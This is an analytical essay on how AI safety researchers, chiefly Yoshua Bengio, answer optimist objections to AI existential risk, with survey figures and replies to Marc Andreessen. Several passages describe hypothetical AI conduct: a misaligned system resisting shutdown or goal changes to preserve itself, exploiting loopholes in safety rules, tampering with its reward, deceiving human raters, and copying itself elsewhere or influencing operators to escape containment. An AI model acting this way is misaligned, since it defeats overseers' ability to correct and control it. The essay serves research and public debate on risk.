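# Written replies by AI safety researchers to popular optimist objections

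## What counts as a written reply, and how its effect can be measured

Some AI researchers, and many people outside the field, believe that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently end human control of the future. This is usually called existential risk. Sceptics consider such an outcome unlikely, whatever they think of AI's benefits. Since the mid-2010s, people who take the risk seriously have gathered the sceptics' arguments and answered them in essays, FAQs and point-by-point responses to particular authors. Such a text counts as a written reply if it both states and answers optimist objections, which are arguments that the catastrophic risk is unreal, remote, manageable, or insufficient to justify slowing AI development.

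### The argument behind the replies

Most of the replies defend roughly the same argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace two routes to extinction in the literature. On one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by using it to design a pathogen. On the other, an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, which is what the field means by misalignment. Misalignment gets most of the attention, and the case for worrying about it runs as follows:

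1. AI systems go on improving until they match human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and later far exceed them (artificial superintelligence, or ASI).
2. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want from such a system, and they control how it learns more than what it ends up doing, so it may turn out misaligned.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to adopt certain instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its present goals, because these help with nearly everything else.
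4. When people notice the problem and try to shut the system down or change its goals, it resists, and if it is far more capable than they are, it wins.

The usual example of a badly specified goal is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Swoboda and colleagues also include a stage in which the system improves its own design, with each improvement speeding up the next, an idea I. J. Good introduced in 1965. The argument doesn't need this stage. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the best-known reply, points out that an AI as good as the best human AI researchers would already speed up progress enormously, since its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

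Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, also argues that the burden of proof lies with people who see nothing to worry about. They owe the rest of us very strong evidence, he argues, because nobody knows how to make an AGI or ASI behave as its developers intend, and the possible loss includes everyone. A sceptic can accept that each step of the argument is possible and still reject this burden, on the ground that a chain of unproven steps is a poor reason to hold back a useful technology.

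The steps remain largely unproven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by the expert panel that Bengio chairs, states that the evidence does not reliably show whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current systems use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, but this is evidence about component abilities and does not show that they could cause a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the underlying studies for validity and reaches a verdict of weak plausibility. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and warns against reading it as a finding that the risk is low. Readers of the replies therefore mostly have to judge reasoning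 about systems that do not exist yet, with only partial help from experiments.

### Four families of objection

Optimist objections to this argument fall fairly well into four groups. The oldest is that AGI or ASI is impossible, or too far off to think about now. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that Alexander (2016) quoted and answered in *Superintelligence FAQ*. Other optimists expect powerful AI and think it will go well. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told *El País* in April 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. A third group says that we can handle the danger, for example by keeping a dangerous system in a sealed facility with no internet connection. The fourth holds that acting on the risk would mean giving up too much.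 The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this position in a June 2023 essay, which, as Fortune (2023) reported, called for much larger and faster development of AI and attacked the case for guardrails.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, cover much of the same ground from the opposite direction. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive powerful AI, and they find four main ways:

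- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research;
- alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us;
- oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Technical plateau, alignment and oversight roughly restate "it will not happen", "it will go well" and "we can handle it" as forecasts. Many people worried about AI want a ban, so it hardly counts as an optimist objection. Nothing in the scheme matches the complaint about cost, because that complaint is about what to do and can stand whatever the size of the risk. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still think that a long delay to medical research would be worse than taking that risk.

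Humanity needs only one of the four to hold. On this model a person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is the chance that all four fail:

p(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Put every f at one half and the result is one in sixteen, about 6%. Put every f at one fifth and it drops to 0.16%. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Cappelen and colleagues think an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. That depends a good deal on whether the safeguards fail together. If a system clever enough to hide its goals from its trainers can hide them from its overseers too, the failure of alignment makes the failure of oversight more likely, and the last fifth is far too low. For the replies the consequence is that a convincing answer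 to one objection may leave a sceptic's number almost where it was, because something else was holding it down.

In practice, objectors also combine these families of objections. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real" but far enough away that work on capabilities and safety should continue. That is partly a claim about timing and partly one about cost.

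People who compare p(doom) figures should also check how each one defines doom. Swoboda and colleagues restrict existential risk to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but they exclude a world in which AI systems govern and people still run their private lives. The broader usage in this debate, extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control, includes that world.

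### Who wrote the replies

The main texts, in order of date:

- September 2016: Alexander's FAQ, in question-and-answer form, which he based loosely on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- January 2017: MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), by Matthew Gray, which answers 22 points from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
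- May 2021: *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts objections into six categories.
- March 2023: *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy.
- June 2023 onwards: a run of replies to Andreessen, among them Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from a venture capital firm's blog.
- July 2024: Bengio's essay, which came about a year after an FAQ of his own.
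- August 2024: Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, who turn the format round and list arguments for the risk with counterarguments under each.
- January 2025: the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, with the journal version following in March 2026.
- 2025: AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a forecasting group's response to six theses in the essay "AI as Normal Technology".
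- January 2026: the paper by Cappelen and colleagues.

Academics wrote several of these replies (Bengio, Yampolskiy, the philosophers), and people at small research organisations such as MIRI, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project wrote others. But "replies by AI safety researchers" describes the genre only loosely, because some of the best-known replies come from other kinds of writers. Alexander is a blogger, and the replies to Andreessen included one by a podcaster and one on an investor's blog. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a page, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, that condenses Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey for the public. This doesn't count against these writers' arguments, but it does mean that the author's technical authority cannot be what persuades the reader.

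The replies also differ in whether they answer a named text. Gray and the AI Futures Project each do, so a reader can check whether they represent the original fairly, and its author can object. Bengio answers objections he has heard or read in many places. Swoboda and colleagues note that sceptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, with little in academic journals, so they reconstruct the arguments themselves and avoid attributing them to anyone. Working without a named text lets a writer cover far more objections, but risks answering a version that no actual sceptic would defend.

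### Cruxes and motives

A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Gray closes his reply to Cegłowski with five of his own, including that an agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence, and that computing ability feeds back into self-improvement with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. He writes that if he stopped believing any of the five, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's view. He asks for the same in return, so that both sides can focus on questions that would change somebody's mind. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a short post of January 2026, makes the request more bluntly by laying out premises and asking dissenters which one they reject.

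A reply can be right and still have no effect if it doesn't address the objector's crux, the belief their optimism depends on. Bengio answers the objection that AI will never be conscious by saying that danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, not on whether it is conscious. This addresses the crux of someone who was calm because they thought an unconscious machine could not have dangerous aims. But someone who is calm because they expect governments to step in can accept Bengio's point and stay just as calm.

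Answering an objection also differs from explaining why somebody raised it. Yampolskiy separates intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other motives. Both sides question each other's motives. Eleven of Cegłowski's points concern what belief in superintelligence does to people (it resembles a religion, it feeds a hero complex), and Timnit Gebru, a critic of the existential risk debate, has called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Bengio remarks that many arguments for speeding up AI development come from rich individuals and corporate lobbies with money at stake. Gray replies to such arguments that one can mock a clown who says 2+2=4 as easily as a clown who says 2+2=5, whereas showing that a claim implies 0=1 works only against the false one. A person's motives do affect how far to trust their word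 about something outsiders cannot check, such as what goes on inside a company, but they have very little bearing on an argument whose steps are all on the page.

### Why persuasion is hard to observe

Judging a reply's reasoning is much easier than finding out whether it changed anyone's mind. One difficulty is that readers select themselves. Grace and Young invited people to vote on each of their ten arguments, but the voters were readers of a blog about the future of AI, and people who think the subject is silly are unlikely to have reached the poll. Opinions also change with events. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, expected its level of ability to be decades away, so anyone who became worried in 2023 may have been reacting to the chatbot as well as to an essay. People who say "good point" to a friend or a researcher may also just be politely ending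 the conversation. Survey researchers call one form of this a demand effect, in which respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

Each kind of evidence about the replies has limits. The texts show which objections the writers took seriously and whether the answers hold up, but not who believed them. An exchange in which the optimist writes back can expose a misreading or identify the point on which the disagreement depends, but few people write back, and those who do have a public position to defend. Events can count against an objection that makes a prediction, say about the pace of progress, but they cannot settle claims about systems that nobody has built. Surveys record how common a view is in a group at a given date, but rarely why anyone holds it. An expert's percentage is also not a measurement of the risk, since, as Grace and Young note, most of the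 expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. An experiment that measures opinions before and after reading, as Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) did, comes closest to isolating the effect of a text, especially with a control group. But the result holds only for those texts and readers, often over a short time, and it may be inflated if readers give the answers they think the experimenter wants. People who change their minds in public can name the argument that persuaded them, but their memories may be unreliable, and the many people who read the same argument and were not persuaded leave no record.

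## Yoshua Bengio's answers to thirteen objections

Bengio answered the optimists twice. He published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in 2023, a few months after he began warning the public about advanced AI. In it he explained that he was setting out the arguments partly for his own sake, because he wanted someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. His second reply, an essay published in July 2024, followed a year of public debates, many of them with his friend Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is far smaller.

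### The 2023 dialogue

The FAQ is a dialogue between a sceptic, who asks 23 questions, and a worried expert, who answers them. Before it starts, Bengio asks readers to put a probability on four statements, on the assumption that society and its regulations stay roughly as they are:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build an AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
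- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and at least one of B and C, existing defences will protect us.

He combines the answers into one number:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, treating the two as independent. If a reader gives A 50%, B and C 30% each, and D 80%, the risk is about 5%. If she becomes much more worried about malicious and careless users and raises B and C to 90%, the risk only doubles. If she instead becomes more confident in our defences and raises D to 98%, it falls to 0.5%. So a sceptic who trusts existing defences can agree with nearly everything Bengio says about malice and misalignment and still estimate a small risk.

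Bengio also uses the formula to argue for restricting access to powerful systems. He claims that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That holds if each user is very unlikely to cause a disaster. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of ordering a catastrophe, cutting the number of users from a million to a thousand lowers the chance that somebody does from 63% to 0.1%. But if each user's chance is one in ten thousand, the same cut lowers it only from almost 100% to almost 10%. Access limits would then help far less than he suggests, and much would depend on who the remaining thousand users were.

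Bengio gives his sceptic some good arguments. The sceptic says that researchers often overcome what looked like the last obstacle, only to find another, and that nobody could have worked out aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He also argues that fear of extinction might itself do catastrophic harm if governments used it to justify putting everyone under AI surveillance. At the end, Bengio asks readers to redo the poll privately and see whether their probabilities have changed.

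### Who owes the evidence

Bengio opens his 2024 essay by placing the burden of proof on people who see nothing to worry about, and his replies to the thirteen objections rely heavily on that demand. He thinks the arguments he hears usually fall far short of meeting it, and that many are only the intuitions of people who feel certain.

This is a good argument against complacency, since a hunch that AI will turn out fine is no reason to stop investigating. But people who are worried also need evidence, and stronger claims require more of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a disaster could destroy global institutions and still leave survivors, so anyone who predicts literal extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors. Bengio mostly avoids this difficulty by claiming only that catastrophe is plausible and by counting the loss of freedom and democracy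 among the outcomes he fears.

To justify policies on AI, Bengio appeals to both decision theory, which weighs the probabilities and outcomes of each option, and the precautionary principle, which tells us to avoid actions that might do grave harm even when the evidence is incomplete. He says decision theory recommends precaution. But a rule against any action with some chance of disaster would also count against slowing AI down. People might die of diseases that AI would have cured, a dictatorship might take the lead, or a government might use the slowdown as a pretext for mass surveillance. Bengio replies that humanity can recover from a delay, such as finding the cure for cancer a bit later, but that faster medical progress is worth little if it comes with a risk of everyone dying.

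The strength of that reply depends on the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save ten million lives a year once it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to ten million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by one eighth of a percentage point. That is only a fortieth of a 5% risk, but it is more than the whole of a 0.01% risk, so someone who starts from the lower estimate can't justify the delay even if it removes all the risk, which would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Counting future generations changes this enormously in Bengio's favour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) poses the general problem of how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

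It is also unknown whether delay makes anyone safer, though some forecasts exist. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Taken at face value, the difference amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths, or more than six years of the imaginary medical benefit. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters also agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the panel did not estimate the effects of a deliberate pause by governments, which is different from progress that happens to be slow.

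The surveillance objection does not favour one side as clearly as Bengio's sceptic implies. In the same forecasts, if progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040. Bengio answers that authoritarian governments lack the checks that prevent catastrophic mistakes, so protecting democracy also lowers the existential risk. He then proposes compulsory in-person registration for any internet account that lets its user act online, which a civil libertarian might well see as a step towards authoritarianism. The surveillance objection is one of the best arguments against acting on the risk, but it has no heading in the 2024 essay.

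### The thirteen headings

The essay's headings address groups of people ("for those who think..."), and they fit the four families of objection unevenly:

| Family | Headings, in short |
|---|---|
| It will not happen, or not soon | AGI and ASI are impossible or centuries away; AGI is many decades away; AGI will come but ASI will not |
| It will go well | AGI and ASI will be kind to us; companies will design only well-behaved AI, and existing laws are enough |
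| We can handle it | Open-source AGI is the solution |
| Acting costs too much or achieves too little | Don't delay the benefits; talk of catastrophe hurts work on present harms; the US–China rivalry; treaties will not work; the genie is out of the bottle; this is Pascal's wager; there are no reliable numbers |

Seven of the thirteen are about whether to act.

### Impossible, or a long way off

Bengio answers the objection that AGI is impossible much as he answers the one about consciousness. He argues that an AI may "just predict the next word" and lack human-like intelligence, but still solve problems well enough to be dangerous. He adds that science gives no reason to think humans are the most intelligent things possible, which is enough to answer anyone who says AGI cannot happen.

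The claim that AGI is decades away is more modest and harder to answer. Bengio grants that current systems have real gaps in reasoning and planning, and that closing them may take new breakthroughs. He replies that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody can honestly be certain AGI is further off than that. Expert opinion gives him some support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. When the survey asked instead about automating every *occupation*, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. Forecasts that shift by almost seventy years with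 the wording are poor evidence for any particular date, but they do show uncertainty, which is all Bengio's argument needs.

This does not answer the Wright brothers objection, because rules written early for an unknown machine may still be the wrong rules. Bengio accepts that this is a real dilemma. He answers that monitoring, licensing, audits and tests of dangerous capabilities suit any hazardous technology, and that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, long before anyone had built a reactor. His answer is a fair defence of general-purpose oversight, but a weaker one of measures whose details depend on what the machine turns out to be, such as a ban on a certain design.

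To the objection that AGI will never become ASI, Bengio replies that an AI need only match the best AI researchers, because its owner could run many copies of it, just as one GPT-4 serves millions of users. He adds that the copies would build better AI, which would speed up the work further, so the step from AGI to ASI might take only months.

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers gains 100,000 copies that are each as good as one of them. Its workforce grows about a hundredfold, and if progress grew in proportion, ten years of research would take about five weeks. But AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A simple way for an economist to write this down is

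speed of progress = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

where L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If K stays fixed while L grows a hundredfold, progress speeds up tenfold when *a* is 0.5 and only about two and a half times when *a* is 0.2. The copies also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

Optimists have good reason to press this point, which Bengio's essay does not answer. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least damaging changes, though the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The median answer was a 41–60%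 chance that the argument for a feedback loop is broadly correct, in a version where technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after matching them was only 10%, rising to 60% after thirty years. So Bengio's argument makes ASI hard to rule out, but the typical researcher expected the step from human-level AI to ASI to take much longer than months.

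### Kind machines and careful companies

Bengio replies to the hope that AGI and ASI will be kind by arguing that an AI with a goal of preserving itself would resist being switched off, and might do so by controlling or getting rid of us. People and countries make deals when neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and that balance might not exist between humans and an ASI. His argument doesn't require every AI to have such a goal. A few people who would welcome rule by machines could deliberately give it to an AI, and it could also emerge as an instrumental goal. An optimist may argue that systems trained on so much human writing might absorb human decency. Bengio says only that we cannot assume they will be like us, and that the burden of proof is on the optimist.

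Bengio has a better answer to the natural expectation that companies will want safe products, since an AI that kills everyone kills the shareholders too. He points to thalidomide and fossil fuel companies as cases where profit conflicted with public safety. With AI, the company takes the gains while everyone shares the risk, and the uncertainty is so great that developers can easily persuade themselves they will find a solution in time. Laws exist to deal with this kind of conflict, and here he introduces his argument about loopholes.

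Developers give an AI a goal G and a safety rule S, probably written in ordinary language. Any such rule has several possible readings, and only some of them capture what its writers meant. If the AI can easily reach G without breaking S on any reading, no problem arises. If it can't, it has to search for plans that reach G and satisfy S on at least one reading. A better problem-solver searches more widely, so it finds more of these plans, including ones that the rule's writers never thought of.

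An AI running a firm's sales might be told to double revenue this quarter without misleading customers. If the product isn't good enough to do this through honest advertising, the AI has an incentive to make statements that are literally true but leave customers with a false belief, since these break the rule on one reading and keep it on another. Corporate lawyers do the same with tax codes, and legislators then amend the code. Bengio doubts that we would get many chances to amend the rules for an ASI. The worst loophole he describes is reward tampering, in which a system seizes control of the mechanism that scores its behaviour. It has to keep that control to go on receiving the score, so it acquires a reason to preserve itself that nobody gave it.

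An optimist can object that this describes a hostile lawyer, while developers are trying to train a loyal employee, who will tell the boss on seeing that the sales target and the honesty rule conflict. The sceptic in the 2023 FAQ similarly argues that a system clever enough to understand our values has no alignment problem. Bengio answers that an AI can understand what we want without doing it, and that training it on human ratings teaches it to please and convince the raters, which can mean deceiving them.

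That gives some reason to expect loophole-seeking but doesn't make it inevitable. The argument needs the premise that the system ends up caring more about G, or about its score, than about what people meant by S. Its most valuable lesson is that writing longer rules won't help much with such a system. Whether training produces one is an empirical question, and the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues seem to have accepted part of the argument. Some 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the eleven traits they considered, only taking actions to attain power had a median below an even chance.

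### Open models as a defence

Bengio's 2023 FAQ discusses two simple ways of handling the danger that have no heading in his 2024 piece. The first is to keep the AI in a sealed facility. Bengio notes that its operators would still have to talk to it, that it might influence them, and that companies earn money by connecting their systems to the world. The second is to switch the AI off. Here he relies on Oliver Sourbut's list of difficulties: the system may gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to react, copy itself elsewhere, or become so useful that some people resist switching it off.

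The 2024 essay concentrates on open source, meaning the public release of an AI system's code and trained parameters, or weights. Optimists argue that good users outnumber bad ones, so if everybody has a powerful AI, the well-behaved systems should outnumber the rogue ones and hold them in check. They add that no company or government could then monopolise the technology. Bengio partly agrees. He thinks open release may currently do safety more good than harm, because it lets academics study the models while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. He says the question of whether sharing knowledge freely is always good is painful for him.

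His objection concerns later systems, and it rests on the balance between attack and defence. Having more defenders doesn't help if one attacker can strike first and decisively, and he thinks engineered pathogens are the most likely means. Human armies rarely use them because the disease may infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI. A company can also fix a flaw in a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This answers the argument from numbers fairly well, but his answer to the worry about monopoly is weaker. Bengio admits that the few organisations able to train the largest models would hold immense power, and he proposes to control them with boards that represent many interests, public scrutiny and supervised access for outside researchers. These controls will do little to reassure someone who distrusts governments and large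 companies about equally.

### The price of acting, and the chance that it fails

The researchers whose fears Bengio cites disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that somewhat or much slower global progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 38% chose somewhat or much faster. Support for slowing down may be higher in a newer survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples and questions differ, so the two results don't establish a trend.

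The rivalry between the US and China gives opponents of a slowdown their best practical argument. If America slows down and China does not, the world gets the same dangerous systems a little later, under a government that cares less about individual rights. Bengio takes this seriously because he thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he calls the situation a tragic dilemma. He answers that an uncontrolled ASI would endanger both countries, so both have a reason to avoid one and can fund safety research alongside capabilities. This supports spending more on safety, but it does not show that one country should slow down alone, because the danger remains if the other carries on. He also fears that governments will let the familiar threat of a rival outweigh the unfamiliar threat of an uncontrolled ASI.

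Much therefore depends on treaties, which Bengio acknowledges would be difficult. They would need a common interest and a way to verify compliance, and he says verification is a particular problem because software is easy to change and hide. He sees some hope in controlling chips. Very few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could require hardware that runs only training code approved by an authority both sides trust. Bengio acknowledges that this would fail if somebody found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing, and that it would not help if thieves could steal the weights of a finished model. He mentions one historical case, the Baruch plan, in which the United States unsuccessfully offered to share nuclear technology with the Soviet Union.

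An optimist could say that such a treaty binds only honest countries, and Bengio doesn't refute this in the essay. He argues that partial protection is worth having and that several weak measures together may do what none could alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, holding that stopping the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate.

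Bengio gives the same reply about partial protection to the objection that "the genie is out of the bottle". He concedes that we may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for AGI, but says that lowering the probability of catastrophe would still help. He suggests flexible, principle-based rules like those for aviation, and non-profit organisations that compete to design the best safety tests.

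Some people who want regulation as much as Bengio does object that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other existing harms. Bengio compares this to asking people to stop discussing climate change for the sake of campaigns against child labour, and argues that both camps need the same public oversight. In 2023 he also claimed that publicity about existential risk had sped up regulation in general. His analogy can't establish whether one worry crowds out another, which is a question of fact. A critic could accept that the camps have common interests and still reasonably ask which of them gets the funding and the hearings.

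### Pascal's wager and the 5%

Critics compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should live as though God exists because even a tiny chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite loss. They say you can justify anything by multiplying a tiny probability by the end of the world. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny and that the losses needn't be infinite to matter. In a recent survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5%.

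With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a one-in-ten-trillion chance means less than a thousandth of one death. The tiny chance matters only if you count an astronomical number of future people, and then equally far-fetched scenarios also count, including ones in which caution causes the disaster. This flaw in Pascal-style reasoning doesn't affect an argument based on a 5% risk, so the comparison with Pascal fails if that estimate is about right, or even ten times too high.

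The dispute is then about the 5% figure, which comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Bengio dates the survey to December 2023, but it ran in October according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey put three versions of the question to separate groups, and all three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the 5% is not a forecast of extinction alone. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new figure for the general question.

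| Survey | Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Future AI advances, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |

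The 2023 medians are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so the question about losing control should have the lower median, but its median was twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The rise from 5% to 10% between the surveys also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, already gave at least 10%. In 2024 the share across all three wordings was 51%, so a small shift was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

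The sample matters at least as much as the wording. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts approached in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median is lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median around 50% when the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. It attributes the difference from the survey to a self-selected crowd, altered wording, answer ranges in place of free numbers, and the two years that had passed.

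Estimates for other outcomes differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% and 10% concern mass death, which excludes a loss of control that kills no one and includes disasters that most people survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but it counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. That result and Bengio's 5% therefore measure very different things.

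Bengio's answer requires only that these medians not be tiny, and none of them is. His own 2023 estimate was higher, a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the essay is stronger for relying on other people's estimates. Still, the answer persuades only readers who are willing to defer to the survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* illustrates LeCun's view with a probability below 0.01%, using its own inputs, which he never endorsed. Someone who holds a view like that already knows that many colleagues disagree, and thinks they are mistaken. An optimist can also cite the 2023 survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

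In his last section, on the lack of reliable numbers, Bengio is more cautious about the survey's 5% figure than he was a few paragraphs earlier. He says nobody has a quantitative model of AI's future like those climate scientists use, and he trusts the survey about as much as he would trust economists' long-range forecasts. He considers it an important signal but not enough to drive policy by itself, and he wants readers to weigh it alongside the reasoning about goals and capabilities. That is sensible, but it weakens his reply to the Pascal objection. If the percentage isn't enough without the reasoning, a sceptic who rejects the reasoning about loopholes and copied researchers has little reason to accept the percentage.

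## Replies to Marc Andreessen's essays

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October and extended his argument from AI to technology as a whole. Most of the replies answer the first essay. Several criticize the same sentence, in which Andreessen says that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill you because it isn't alive.

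### What Andreessen argues

Andreessen discusses five risks that people attribute to AI, and accepts one of them.

| Risk | His answer |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | No. It is code that people own and control, and it wants nothing. |
| AI ruins society with hate speech and misinformation | No. The greater danger is the censorship that people demand as a cure. |
| AI takes all the jobs | No. Cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, and that creates new jobs. |
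| AI makes inequality crippling | No. Owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody. |
| AI helps bad people do bad things | Yes. We should enforce the laws we have and use AI for defence. |

Andreessen thinks a greater danger than any of these is that China will win the race for AI and export its methods of controlling people. To prevent this, he proposes that the United States and its allies develop AI as fast as they can.

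Andreessen's discussion of censorship contains a mistake that affects his argument about extinction. He treats "AI alignment" as the term used by people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and asks whose values the AI would have to share. In the safety field, the term mainly means the opposite of misalignment, and Point Nine's rejoinder, written by an investor, uses it that way. So Andreessen spends several paragraphs attacking alignment as thought control and never discusses how developers might fail to control what a system aims at.

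Andreessen argues only briefly against the idea that AI will cause human extinction. He says that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, use and control. He therefore considers it a category error to suppose that AI will develop a mind and a motive to kill us, because this applies to machines an idea that only fits living things.

He adds that the people who fear extinction are being unscientific because they offer no testable hypothesis and can't explain what would prove them wrong or how anyone would recognise the danger zone. He says they fall back on telling him that he can't prove it won't happen. Andreessen is rejecting the burden of proof that Bengio would place on optimists a year later. His question about the danger zone is a good one. Nobody can safely test whether AI would cause extinction, but researchers can test parts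 of the story, such as whether a system deceives its developers or resists changes to its goals. Andreessen's own position is harder to test, because he holds that AI can't have goals since it isn't alive, and on that view nothing an AI does could count as evidence that it has them.

On regulation, Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He expects large AI companies to act like the bootleggers, using other people's fears to win rules that keep out competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. Size is a poor test of that law, since a bank can become both bigger and less likely to fail. Still, the general worry is reasonable, and it applies to Bengio's proposal to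 restrict access to powerful models. Andreessen says the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right, so his argument counts against certain rules but gives no reason to think the danger is small.

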